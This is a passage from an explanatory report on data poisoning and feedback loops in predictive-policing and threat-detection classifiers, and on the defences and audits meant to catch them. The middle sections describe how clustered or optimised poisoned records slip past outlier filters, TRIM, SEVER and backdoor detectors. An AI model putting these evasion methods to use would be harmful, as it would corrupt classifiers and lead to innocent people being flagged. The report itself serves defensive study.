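The share doesn't grow, but the gap in the number of records does. After 1,000 new records, A has 615 on average and B has 410, so the gap has grown from five to 205. Only five of A's records are false, so deleting them at that point would barely lower its share, from 60% to 59.8%.

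If the 1,000 new records had arrived evenly, regardless of what the patrols did, A's share would have fallen to 50.2%. The table extends the example to systems that mix the two kinds of record.

| Share of new records that come from patrols | A's expected share after 1,000 new records |
|---|---|
| 100% | 60.0% |
| 90% | 56.9% |
| 50% | 51.6% |
| 6% | 50.3% |
| None | 50.2% |

The 6% row is close to the ordinary mix of reported crime. According to figures cited in *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024), victims or witnesses report about 80% of these crimes and police at the scene report about 6%. Drug offences are probably nearer the top of the table, since they rarely have a victim who calls the police.

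An early attack works better, because the system has few records. If each area already had 1,000 records, five false ones would raise A's share to only 50.1%. A system that discards old records quickly is also easier to mislead.

The 60% is also only an average. Ensign and colleagues show that A's share in any single run settles at a random value, drawn from a beta distribution set by the starting counts. With 15 records against 10, A has about an 85% chance of ending with more than half. Even without false records, there is a 37% chance that one or the other of two areas with equal crime ends with more than 60%, so an uneven result is poor evidence of an attack.

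### When one area has more crime

If the crime rates differ at all, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols, whatever the starting counts. In Ensign and colleagues' example, patrols find crime on 10% of visits to area A and 11% of visits to area B. A fair split would give B 52.4% of the patrols, but the model eventually gives it 100%.

False records planted in A would therefore eventually lose their effect, but this could take a very long time. Ignoring chance, if A starts with 15 records and B with 10, A stays ahead until the system has added about 1,700 more records. At one visit a day, that would take over 40 years. A real police force makes many more visits but divides them among many more areas.

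Reports from residents weaken the loop. When the system uses both kinds of record, A's long-run share is:

(1 + κ)/2 − √[((1 + κ)/2)² − λκ]

Here λ is A's share of all reported crime. The ratio κ is the two areas' total rate of reported crime divided by the difference between their rates of crime found on patrol, with each multiplied by the weight the system gives that kind of record. If reports match the true crime rates and count as much as officers' discoveries, κ is 21 in this example. B's share then settles at 53.6%, close to the fair share of 52.4%.

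The formula does not include the starting counts, so the effect of five false records planted once would fade. A sustained campaign would have a lasting effect because it changes the reports. If false calls permanently raised A's reported rate from 10% to 12%, A's share would settle at 51.1%, above B's, even though A has less crime.

### Throwing away some of the evidence

Ensign and colleagues propose discarding some of the crimes that patrols discover. If officers go to A 90% of the time, the system keeps 10% of the crimes they discover there and 90% of those they discover in B. In the example of the five false records, A gets 60% of the patrols and B gets 40%, so the system would keep 40% of the discoveries in A and 60% of those in B. New records would then come equally from both areas, and A's share would move back towards half.

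The researchers tested this on two parts of Oakland, California, with 609 and 379 past drug incidents. Based on estimated drug use, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first. The ordinary urn model eventually sent all of them there, while the corrected one settled near 56.7%. In simulations of PredPol, the commercial forecasting program, the uncorrected results varied greatly from run to run, while the corrected ones fluctuated around the right share.

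The correction stops patrols from multiplying an error, but it doesn't filter out false records. It also doesn't adjust residents' reports, so a false phone call would count in full. The proof assumes that both reports and discoveries follow the true crime rate, and Ensign and colleagues warn that the correction might fail if they don't.

### Drug crime in Oakland

The Oakland data came from an earlier simulation, *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016), which started much of this debate. Lum and Isaac combined a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's make-up to estimate where drug users lived. Drug use appeared fairly even across the city, but police recorded about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

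Lum and Isaac then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at roughly twice the rate of white people, and people of other races at 1.5 times the white rate, although estimated drug use was about the same in all groups. These figures come from the existing records, without any feedback.

To add the feedback loop, they assumed police would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed the extra crimes back into the data. The algorithm became increasingly confident that most crime was in the places it had already targeted. Because the 20% wasn't measured, the simulation shows how a loop could develop but not how strong it would be in practice.

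Critics objected that PredPol doesn't forecast drug crime and uses crime reports, not arrests. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's reply, *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, says that the Oakland data were crime reports, including incidents that led to no arrest. It also argues that uneven reporting by the public would distort forecasts just as uneven policing does. But public reports don't automatically increase when more officers arrive, so this second argument supports a claim about bias better than one about runaway feedback. Oakland itself never tested the forecasts. The Appeal's *Setting the Record Straight on Predictive Policing and Race* reports that the city budgeted $158,400 for PredPol and then cancelled the contract.

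### Victims' reports can mislead too

Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested a forecast that learned only from victims' crime reports. They simulated six years of crime in Bogotá, Colombia. They used a survey of about 10,000 residents to set the amount of crime in each of 19 districts and the share that victims reported, which ranged from 13% to 33%. A model similar to PredPol's then picked 50 one-kilometre squares a day as hot spots.

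In Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, the model predicted about a fifth of the true number of hot spots. In Kennedy, where victims reported 28%, it predicted 26% too many hot spots. On average, a square in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much real crime as one in Kennedy before the model would flag it. A much simpler model that averaged past crime counts made similar mistakes.

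Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate brought the number of hot spots closer to the truth, but the model often placed them in the wrong squares within a district. The correction raises the forecast for every square in a district by the same factor, even though victims in some squares have reported more than victims in others.

The simulation includes no patrols and no feedback, so these errors come entirely from who reports crime. False calls could have a similar effect. In a district where 20 of 100 crimes are reported, adding eight false calls would produce as many records as a 28% reporting rate.

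### What happened in field trials

The main evidence against a large racial effect comes from Los Angeles. *Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015) compared an algorithm's forecasts with those of police analysts there. Between November 2011 and January 2013, three police divisions gave officers daily maps with 20 small boxes to patrol. Whether the algorithm or an analyst chose the boxes was random, and the officers did not know which had chosen them.

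Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, later examined the arrests. They found no significant difference in the racial or ethnic make-up of those arrested between algorithm days and analyst days, either across the divisions or inside the boxes. Total arrests in the divisions did not rise. Inside the boxes, arrests roughly doubled on algorithm days, but those boxes also had more crime. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

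The trial is good evidence that switching from analysts to this algorithm did not noticeably change who was arrested. It is weaker evidence about the feedback loop, because the analysts' maps and the algorithm's maps both drew on the same police division's experience, and any distortion already in the records could have affected both. The algorithm also learned from reported burglaries, car thefts and thefts from cars, which victims usually report. Brantingham and colleagues say that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses arrests or offences that police have more discretion to pursue. R Street's *What Works in American Policing, Part 6* notes that several of the original trial's researchers had a financial stake in PredPol.

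Patrols might also weaken the loop by preventing crime. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) reports that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in long-standing ones during the Pittsburgh trial. Officers made only four arrests in 20,000 patrols, according to Akpinar and colleagues, so few arrest records could have fed a loop. But a trial in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no significant fall in crime. The Shreveport model also counted recent juvenile arrests and residents on probation or parole, so past police activity could affect its forecasts.

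### Baltimore and the older alternative

*A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated policing in Baltimore to compare forecasting software with traditional hot-spot policing, which sends officers to places with many past crimes. Both developed bias through feedback, which suggests that the loop isn't unique to forecasting software. Over 300 simulated days, the software was more accurate and on average less biased, but its bias grew faster, so it might become the more biased of the two over a longer period.

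When the researchers trained PredPol's method on all crime records from 2018 and 2019, the loop unexpectedly tended to send more officers to white neighbourhoods. The Oakland pattern therefore doesn't necessarily apply to other cities or kinds of crime, and a false record could have different effects in different places.

Semsar and colleagues say that Baltimore's police have used forecasting tools since around 2018 without first studying their likely long-term effects. The simulation cannot show whether a feedback loop has developed in the tools the police use.

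### Would planted records behave the same way?

These studies deal with data that is biased, incomplete or skewed by chance. None of them deliberately planted false records and then ran the feedback loop, so applying their results to an attack is an inference. That inference is safe for the urn model, where a false ball has exactly the same effect as a true one, but less safe for real software and officers.

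The studies also concern places, not people. A person could have faced a similar loop in Operation LASER, because a high score could lead to more police contacts, some of which added points. But a system that flags people may have an advantage over the urn model, in which a patrol that finds nothing leaves no record. An officer who stops a driver and finds nothing could record the driver as harmless, and the software could learn from that.

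The closest test of planted records is *The Logic of Data Bias and Its Impact on Place-Based Predictive Policing* (Brantingham, 2018), which studied officers who record offences as more serious than they were. Brantingham, who discloses that he co-founded PredPol, simulated 620 crimes in one place, added between 2% and 20% more, and re-estimated a PredPol-type model. The model predicts a steady background rate of crime plus a temporary rise after each incident. When he added less than 5%, or about 31 records, the changes in the model's estimates were no larger than natural variation.

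That result probably understates what an attacker could do, because Brantingham scattered the extra crimes at random and measured the model's general settings instead of its daily forecasts. With his illustrative settings, the model forecasts 0.5 crimes for the next day in a place with no recent incidents. One new record adds about 0.6, so a single false report would more than double the forecast, although the effect would almost disappear after a day.

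Whether that sends a patrol depends on how the other places rank. Brantingham notes that if police can visit 20 places, a small increase could move the place ranked 21st onto the list. Officers sent there might then record real offences that keep it on the list. His simulation stops before that step, so it doesn't show how long the effect of one false report would last.

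## Can poisoned data be filtered out or made harmless?

Correcting a feedback loop keeps a false record from multiplying but leaves it in the training data. An operator can try data sanitisation, which means finding and removing suspicious examples before or during training. Another option is robust training, which keeps the examples but limits how much a few of them can change the classifier. Both work fairly well against crude attacks that affect everyone's results, but much less well against attacks on one person or a small group.

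### Checking each message before the filter learns from it

Nelson and colleagues tried two defences against their own attacks on SpamBayes. One of them, reject on negative impact (RONI), measures how much harm a new message would do to the filter:

1. Draw 20 messages at random from the existing mail for training and 50 for testing.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one.
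3. Compare how many of the 50 test messages each filter gets wrong.
4. Repeat with four more random draws, average the differences, and reject the new message if it does significant harm.

The researchers ran this test on 120 ordinary spam messages and seven variants of the dictionary attack, 15 times each. On average, each attack message made the filter misjudge at least 6.8 more legitimate emails, while each ordinary spam message caused at most 4.4 more such errors. A cut-off between those figures caught all the attack messages and rejected no ordinary spam.

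The gap is narrower than might be expected from the perfect score. About 25 of the 50 test messages were legitimate, and training on just one ordinary spam message could make the filter misclassify more than a sixth of them, probably because it had only 20 other messages to learn from. An attacker who knew the cut-off could try shorter word lists that each did less harm. The researchers called the experiment preliminary and planned larger ones.

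RONI missed the focused attack, since the old mail used for testing may contain nothing like the targeted email. Any check that measures harm on known examples has the same weakness. If the test data include no nurses driving home from night shifts, poison aimed at those nurses will look harmless.

The other defence moves the filter's two thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as legitimate mail, so spam may still score higher even when the old thresholds no longer suit. The researchers trained a filter on half the mail, scored the other half, and calculated this for each possible threshold t:

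g(t) = spam scoring below t / (spam scoring below t + legitimate mail scoring above t)

They set the lower and upper thresholds where g was 0.05 and 0.95, or 0.10 and 0.90. Legitimate mail therefore makes up only 5% or 10% of the messages on the wrong side of the upper threshold.

With these thresholds, the dictionary attack never got legitimate mail marked as spam, and only a moderate amount became "unsure". But almost all the spam became "unsure" too, even when the attack made up just 1% of the mail, so users would have to sort nearly all of it themselves. The paper reports no test of moving the thresholds against the focused attack. Moving the thresholds would probably help less against that attack, because it changes the order of the scores by raising one email's score above the others.

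### Removing the outliers

Retraining a filter several times for every new example is slow, so operators more often remove examples that look different from the rest. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five defenses of this kind in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*.

| Filter | What it removes |
|---|---|
| L2 | Examples far from the average of their class |
| Slab | Examples far from that average along the line joining the two classes' averages |
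| Loss | Examples that a model trained on all the data fits badly |
| SVD | Examples that don't fit the few main patterns in the data |
| k-NN | Examples whose fifth-nearest neighbour is far away |

Each of the five filters removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and the attacker could add poison equal to 3% of the clean data. None of the older attacks the researchers tried got past the filters, but they then designed three new ones that could get past all five.

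The new attacks put many poisoned examples in nearly the same place. Six almost identical false records each have five close neighbours, so the k-NN filter keeps them. The loss filter is also more likely to miss them, because fitting a tight cluster reduces a model's training loss more than fitting one stray point does. The SVD filter may treat a large enough cluster as one of the main patterns in the data. Koh and colleagues proved that, for two standard types of linear classifier, repeated copies of just two poisoned points, one in each class, can achieve whatever many different points can. Deleting duplicates would not solve the problem, since the attacker can add small random differences to the copies.

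Clustering doesn't get poisoned points past the L2 and slab filters, because 3% of the data can hardly move a class average. To get past these filters, the attacker works out their limits and searches for the most damaging points within those limits. One attack speeds up the search by first choosing a decoy, a classifier that makes many mistakes on new data but few on the training data. The attacker then calculates which points would make training produce that decoy.

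With the filters in place, the attacks raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on a set of Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The spam classifier was trained on 4,137 messages plus about 124 poisoned ones. The 24% includes both missed spam and blocked legitimate mail, so the false-alarm rate could be higher or lower. The attacker also knew a great deal, including the clean training data, the training method and even the test messages. A human reader might have caught some of the poison, because word counts that pass a filter may not correspond to any readable sentence.

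Koh and colleagues found that a heavier penalty on complicated rules (a larger λ in the training formula) can make a classifier easier to poison, because the model becomes less able to fit the few poisoned points as exceptions. This can happen even though the heavier penalty reduces how far any single example can move the model.

*Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) attributes the failures to common filters' assumption that poisoned data lies far from clean data. That assumption may not hold when labels are flipped within a small group. In the earlier example, the false records about nurses describe ordinary journeys, and only the labels are wrong.

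### Four defences against attacks on a group

Jagielski and colleagues tested four defences against their own subpopulation attacks. The first, TRIM, trains a model on all the data and ranks every example by its loss, which measures how badly the model fits that example. TRIM then sets aside the examples with the highest loss, retrains on the rest and ranks everything again, repeating this until the set it keeps stops changing. SEVER also works in rounds, but it scores each example by its gradient, the change to the model that would make it fit that example better, and removes examples that skew the average gradient.

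Both methods need an estimate of how many records to remove. The researchers gave them the exact number of poisoned records, which no real operator would know. The table shows the rise in error, in percentage points, for four badly affected groups in the test on classifying faces as male or female. The attacker had added two false records for every genuine member of each group.

| | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
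|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 48 | −2 | 17 |
| Group 2 | 31 | 6 | 17 |
| Group 3 | 29 | 19 | 18 |
| Group 4 | 24 | 26 | 18 |

TRIM reduced the average damage from 33 points to about 12, and SEVER reduced it to about 18. Despite the lower average, TRIM left the fourth group slightly worse off than no defence at all. The results were just as uneven at the lowest dose of half a false record per member, where one group's damage stayed at 12 points with TRIM and rose to 13 with SEVER. On film reviews, TRIM made no difference when the researchers retrained only the network's last layer, and cut the damage by only about 8% when they retrained the whole network.

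TRIM can make an attack worse by deleting the wrong records. Jagielski and colleagues showed this by creating three groups of 20 artificial examples and adding 30 poisoned ones to the second group. The model fit the poisoned examples, so the clean examples in that group had the higher loss and TRIM removed them. SEVER failed in a similar way.

The same could happen to the night-shift nurses. If TRIM is set to remove 41 records, the number the attacker added, it could delete the nurses' 40 honest records instead of the attacker's. Every record left in the cluster would then be labeled "threat".

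The other two defences come from work on backdoors and use the features inside a trained network. Activation clustering groups the examples by those features and removes clusters that look suspicious. Spectral signatures scores each example by how far its features stand out from the main pattern and removes those with the highest scores. The researchers tried both on the worst-hit group in each dataset.

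| | Poison found | Training data removed | Damage before | Damage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, activation clustering | 100% | 25.7% | 22.2 points | 18.8 points |
| Faces, spectral signatures | 45.0% | 15% | 22.2 points | 29.0 points |
| Film reviews, activation clustering | 44.7% | 31.1% | 50.6 points | 47.7 points |
| Film reviews, spectral signatures | 13.3% | 15% | 50.6 points | 51.7 points |

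Activation clustering found all the poison in the face data, but it also discarded so much genuine data that the group gained little and error outside the group rose by 3.8 points. On the film reviews, spectral signatures did no better than removing 15% of the data at random, which would have caught about 15% of the poison.

### Honest records that look like poison

A filter that removes unusual records can hurt a small group even when nobody has attacked the data. Suppose an operator has 100,000 harmless drivers' records and removes the 5% furthest from the average. Those 5,000 records could include all 40 from the nurses, and nobody would notice the loss. If there had been an attack, the filter might also delete the attacker's false records, which would look odd among genuine threats. With both sets gone, the classifier would have no training data on nurses and would classify them like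 whichever other drivers they most resembled.

*FairOD* (2020) explains why bias against minority groups is hard to avoid in outlier detection. Outlier detectors look for rare examples, and members of minority groups are rare in the data by definition. The paper found that a minority's outlier scores rose as the group became smaller relative to the majority. It studied detectors that flag people directly, for example for fraud, but if an operator used one to clean training data, the same bias would cause it to delete the minority's honest records.

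*Picket* (2020) measured this loss by calculating the share of clean records that filters kept in each group. The researchers corrupted 20% of the records in two demographic datasets and had each filter remove 20%. For certain traits, some filters kept a larger share of the majority's clean records than of the minority's. The corruption was noise rather than a planned attack, but that matters little because the measure covers only clean records. An operator could not calculate this share for real data without knowing which records were clean.

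A more recent study, *Like Oil and Water* (2025), looked at a defence against deliberate poisoning called EPIc. In some settings EPIc removed almost all the poison, but it also removed significantly more examples from under-represented groups than from well-represented ones. The trained models then did worse on the under-represented groups, and overall accuracy made the defence look better than it was.

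According to the same study, robust training can have this effect without deleting any data. Some methods, including several for federated learning, make unusual examples harder for the model to learn. This limits the influence of poisoned records, but the model also learns less from a minority's genuine records.

A filter can compare each record only with others from the same group, so that a minority record doesn't look suspicious merely because it differs from the majority. *Towards Fair Classification against Poisoning Attacks* (2022) describes an attack that evades SEVER and a nearest-neighbour filter by placing poison close to clean examples with the same label. Its proposed defence looks for unusual records within each subgroup of each class. The operator then retrains without those records and checks whether accuracy and fairness improve on clean validation data.

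This defense is similar to RONI, but it tests sets of records and checks results by group. It needs trusted validation records for every group, and it can protect only groups the operator has thought to define, which are unlikely to include night-shift nurses.

### A limit on the average error

A defence that survives every known attack may still fail against a new one. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, therefore calculated an upper limit on the damage from any attack of a given size. Their defender deletes everything outside an allowed region and trains on the rest. For any candidate model, the attacker can do no worse than put all the poison at the point in that region that the model gets most wrong. This gives each model an upper limit:

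U = average penalty on the clean data + ε × largest penalty possible inside the region

Here ε is the ratio of poisoned data to clean data. The smallest U that any model can achieve is an approximate limit on the damage, and calculating it also produces an attack that often does nearly that much damage.

The limit was reassuringly low for two sets of images, one of handwritten 1s and 7s and the other of dogs and fish. Even with 30% poison, no attack the researchers tried raised the error rate above 4%, and the calculated limits were 7% and 10%. But this filter used the true average of each class, which a real operator would have to estimate from possibly poisoned data. When the filter used estimated averages instead, 30% poison raised the error rate on the handwritten digits to 40%. With no more than 5% poison, the researchers could still show that both sets were resistant.

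Film reviews were much easier to attack. Just 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%, even though the filter was given the true averages. Steinhardt and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant words in the reviews, which make poison easier to hide. Emails and case notes may have the same weakness.

A limit on average error does little to protect someone in a small group, since even a 1% limit could allow every member to be misjudged. The calculation also assumes that removing outliers from the clean data barely changes the model. That may be true on average, but those outliers could be the people an attacker wants to incriminate.

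### A guarantee for each person

In the stricter sense, a certified defence comes with a proof that a given prediction will stay the same if no more than a stated number of training examples are poisoned. Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020) gave such a guarantee against flipped labels in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*. They argued that decisions such as parole need a guarantee for each individual, because a guarantee about the average doesn't show who the exceptions are.

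Their method can be pictured as making many copies of the training data and reversing each label in each copy with probability q. The operator trains a classifier on every copy and takes the majority verdict. An attacker who flips a few labels beforehand changes the mix of copies only slightly, because random flipping would have produced many of the same copies anyway. If p is the share of classifiers that agree with the majority, the verdict cannot change as long as the number of labels the attacker flips is at most:

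log(4p(1 − p)) / [2(1 − 2q) log(q/(1 − q))]

When q is 0.4, a verdict with 99% agreement is guaranteed to withstand 19 flipped labels and one with 90% agreement is guaranteed to withstand six, but one with 60% agreement has no guarantee. With more noise, the same level of agreement protects against more flips, but that level is harder to reach. Rosenfeld and colleagues also derived a more exact calculation that guarantees protection against about twice as many flips.

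The operator doesn't have to train all those classifiers. The researchers used a simple linear method in which each person's score is a weighted sum of the training labels, so they could calculate a safe lower limit for p directly.

The defence was tested on 1,800 training photographs of dogs and fish. Without it, an attacker could change more than 99% of the verdicts on new photographs by flipping at most 23 training labels for each one. With it, 81.3% of the verdicts were correct and guaranteed not to change under an attack of that size. The defence makes a classifier somewhat less accurate when nobody attacks it. On handwritten 1s and 7s, the defended classifier was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended one.

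This version covers only changes to existing labels. An attacker who can add new records, as an outsider usually would, falls outside the guarantee.

### A vote among 50 models

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, designed a defence that covers added, deleted and altered records. It has three steps:

1. A fixed formula assigns each training record to one of k slices, using only the contents of that record.
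2. The operator trains a separate model on each slice.
3. Every model votes on each new input, and the verdict with the most votes wins.

An added record goes into only one slice, so it can change at most one vote. Altering other records or changing their order does not help the attacker, because neither affects which slice a record goes to.

Suppose 50 models classify a driver, and 40 vote "no threat" while 10 vote "threat". An attacker must change 15 votes to force a 25–25 tie, so 14 added records cannot change the verdict, whatever they contain. The table gives the guarantee for this driver and two others.

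| Votes for "no threat" and "threat" | Changed votes needed for a tie | Added records that cannot alter the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 50–0 | 25 | 24 |
| 40–10 | 15 | 14 |
| 27–23 | 2 | 1 |

If the operator settles ties in favour of "no threat", each guarantee covers one more record. Altering a record counts as two changes because the old version leaves one slice and the new version may enter another, so the driver with a 40–10 vote is safe against seven altered records.

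The driver with a 27–23 vote has almost no protection. Two well-placed false records could produce a tie, and a third would get the driver flagged. The attack might need more than three in practice, since one false record among the thousands in a slice may not change that model's vote, but the guarantee doesn't rule out an attack with only three. A close vote is likely for anyone whose ordinary behaviour resembles that of known threats, such as a reporter who travels to meet militants. These people are at the greatest risk of a false alarm even without an attack, and the vote gives them the least protection against poisoning.

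An operator could better protect innocent people by requiring more votes before raising an alert. If the system needed 40 "threat" votes, an attacker would have to change 17 votes to get the driver with 23 flagged. But a real threat with 42 votes would then escape if an attacker changed only three.

The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the verdict is right. If the honest data already produce a 10–40 vote against an innocent driver, the defence makes that mistake as hard to change as a correct verdict.

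Fifty models also cannot guarantee the nurses' safety from 41 false records, because even a unanimous vote withstands no more than 25. More models would raise that limit, but each would have less training data. With only 40 honest records about nurses, about 22 of the 50 models would probably be trained without any. Levine and Feizi's results show how large this trade-off can be. The last column gives the number of training images that could be added or deleted with at least half the test images still classified correctly.

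| Data | Models | Accuracy without poison | Poison withstood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| Traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |

Handwritten digits are easy to recognise, so a model can learn a lot from 50 of them. CIFAR-10 images are harder, and splitting the dataset into more slices reduced both accuracy and protection. Nine images are less than 0.02% of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images.

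The results are much better if the operator can trust everything except the labels. In a second version of the method, every model learns general features from all the examples without their labels, then trains on the labels in its own slice only. With 1,000 models, this version was 89% accurate on CIFAR-10 and withstood 392 flipped labels for half the test images, compared with 175 for Rosenfeld and colleagues' method. It would suit a police database in which the people and stops are real and an officer has falsified only the gang label, but it would not cover records of invented people.

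*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) strengthens voting's guarantee by using each example to train several models in a controlled way. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that voting also protects against backdoors, provided the trigger works only if the training data was poisoned.

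Defenses may not get much better than voting. If the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) is correct, voting comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection, as long as the individual models learn as much as they can from few examples.

### Rare threats and real detectors

Most of these tests used stand-ins for threat-detection data. RONI, the moving thresholds and the five outlier filters were all tested on spam, and the tests of RONI and the moving thresholds counted blocked legitimate mail separately from other errors. The certified methods were tested on digits, photographs, traffic signs and film reviews. *Like Oil and Water* compares how well a model performs on different groups, which is not the same as comparing false-alarm rates.

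*Rapid Poison* tested one recent defence on a threat detector, which was to change the language model. The change was not guaranteed to work, and the researchers measured false alarms by topic, not by who was asking.

The certified methods may also work less well in practice than in tests on balanced data, because known threats may be very rare. The SKYNET test had 100,000 harmless phone users and six known couriers. With those numbers, splitting the couriers among 50 models would leave at least 44 models with no example of a threat. Even if smoothing reversed only one label in 10,000, as in the test on dogs and fish, it would mislabel about ten harmless people as threats in each copy of the data, more than the number of real couriers. With 6,000 known threats instead of six, each of the 50 models would have about 120 to learn from, and ten random false ones would hardly matter.

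## How can operators and wrongly flagged people find out and put it right?

Automatic filtering struggles to protect groups like the night-shift nurses because operators cannot tell from the data alone which records about them are true. To find out, operators can record who supplied each label, check the label against a second source and investigate when someone disputes an alert. These precautions can also reveal insider falsification and honest mistakes, since they don't depend on why someone entered a false record.

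| Safeguard | Most useful against | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log of where each label came from | Many false records from one account, or later tampering | False records spread across many trusted sources |
| Two independent sources for a "threat" label | Label flipping and one officer's inventions | Dictionary and clean-label attacks, whose labels are correct |
| Separate, trusted test set | Attacks on everyone, or on a group in the test set | Attacks on one person |
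| False-alarm rates by group | Subpopulation attacks and triggers that one group carries | Damage to groups nobody has defined |
| Tracing and retraining | Any attack, once someone notices a wrong alert | Alerts that nobody questions |

### Recording and checking the labels

A log entry should record the person or program that supplied the label, the date and the evidence behind it. It should also list every version of the training data that included the record. A hash, a short number calculated from the record's contents, lets the operator detect later changes, because editing the record changes the hash. It cannot show that the label was true in the first place, so an invented gang card would also have a valid hash.

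The 41 false records in the nurses example look plausible among the rest of the data, but sorting by source might show that they all came from one account in a single week. An attacker could use 41 accounts instead, but that takes more work. The log can also expose copying. If every gang card listed its original evidence, five cards based on the same stop would count as one piece of evidence.

Requiring a second source makes false labels much rarer only if the two sources are independent. Suppose each source wrongly labels a harmless person a threat 1% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will be wrong about the same person only 0.01% of the time. If the second source copies the first in half of all cases, that rises to about 0.5%, so the extra check removes only about half the errors.

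Real systems often fail this test. CalGang required two criteria for an entry, but one officer could supply both from a single stop. Antivirus engines have copied one another's verdicts, and the "defamation" attack fooled many of them at once. A second source should therefore have its own evidence, such as video of the stop or a test of what the file does. Under this rule, the operator will have to discard some real threats that only one source can confirm, which is a problem when known threats are scarce.

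### Auditing each new version

A trusted test set contains cases whose labels someone has checked by investigation. The operator keeps it where nobody who supplies training data can change it, and runs every new version of the classifier on it before deploying that version. The results need to be separated by group.

Suppose a system screens one million harmless people, 10,000 of whom belong to one group. The false-alarm rate is 1% for everyone until poisoning raises the group's rate to 20%.

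| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms outside the group | 9,900 | 9,900 |
| False alarms in the group | 100 | 2,000 |
| Overall false-alarm rate | 1% | 1.19% |
| Group's share of all false alarms | 1% | 16.8% |

The overall rate rises by only 0.19 percentage points, which a change in travel patterns over a holiday might also cause. But the group's share of false alarms rises almost seventeenfold. If real threats were rare, an operator who counted all alerts without knowing which were false would see nearly the same change.

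A test set needs enough people from each group. With 20 harmless members of a group, the operator might investigate whenever the classifier flags two or more. If the group's false-positive rate were still 1%, the operator would investigate after about 1.7% of tests. If an attack had raised the rate to 20%, the operator would investigate after about 93%. With only five harmless members, the same rule would catch the attack about a quarter of the time.

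The operator can choose groups to audit with the same clustering that attackers use to choose a target, so it doesn't have to know about the nurses in advance. But with 100 clusters of 20 people each, chance alone would cause one or two needless investigations after every retraining.

Comparing people by race or religion requires sensitive data that the operator may not be allowed to hold. In July 2026 the European Union amended its main AI law, the AI Act, to let providers and users of any AI system process such data, but only where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias (Mondaq, *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today*, 2026).

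Group rates won't reveal an attack on one person, so the operator can also run the old and new versions of the classifier on the same recent records and list everyone whose verdict has changed. If those records include the target, the target will be on the list, though perhaps with thousands of other people.

### Tracing a wrong alert and removing its cause

Once someone identifies a wrong alert, the operator has to work out which training records caused it. This is easy with a nearest-neighbour classifier, because the verdict comes from a few similar records that a person can read. For many other models, the operator can estimate how much the score of person x would change if training record i were missing:

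change in score ≈ (1/n) · ∇s(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here n is the number of training records. The term ∇s(x) describes how the person's score responds to small changes in the model's parameters, and ∇ℓᵢ describes how the penalty on record i responds to the same changes. H measures how sharply the average penalty curves around the trained model. A large negative result means the record raised the score a lot, so the operator should read it first. The estimate works well for simple models such as logistic regression but can be unreliable for large neural networks.

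Checking records one at a time can also miss an attack. Suppose an attacker adds 60 false records about nurses to 40 genuine ones, and the classifier follows the majority. Removing any one false record leaves 59 against 40, so the result doesn't change and no single record seems responsible. If the operator has logged each record's source, they can instead leave out everything from one account and see whether the alert disappears.

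Deleting false records from a database doesn't change a classifier that has already learned from them. The operator has to retrain it, and can use the last version from before the contamination in the meantime. If the classifier consists of 50 models that each trained on a separate slice of the data and vote on each case, the operator needs to retrain only the models whose slices contained a false record.

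The operator may also have to remove some accurate records, because in a feedback loop most of the damage can come from genuine records that extra patrols produced. The operator should then rescore everyone flagged since the false records arrived and tell anyone who acted on the old alerts. This is possible only if the system recorded which version of the classifier raised each alert.

### A cancelled alert that still brought armed police

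Many operators rely on a person to check alerts before anyone acts on them. A case in Baltimore County, Maryland, shows that this can fail even when the reviewer is right. The detector made an ordinary mistake, with no sign of poisoning.

On 20 October 2025 Taki Allen, aged 16, was waiting with three friends outside Kenwood High School after football practice. The district's cameras feed Omnilert, a program that searches images for guns. It flagged him, and Omnilert's own monitoring team looked at the image and passed it on because it "closely resembled a gun being held", a spokesperson said in The Baltimore Banner's *Baltimore County school gun detection system mistook a bag of chips*. The official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) continues:

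- At 7:04 p.m. the system sent the alert to the district for review.
- By 7:06 two school safety officials and a police representative had reviewed and cancelled it.
- At 7:17 the principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct.
- At 7:23 the first officer arrived, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

Police pointed guns at Allen, handcuffed him and searched him. He had a Doritos bag.

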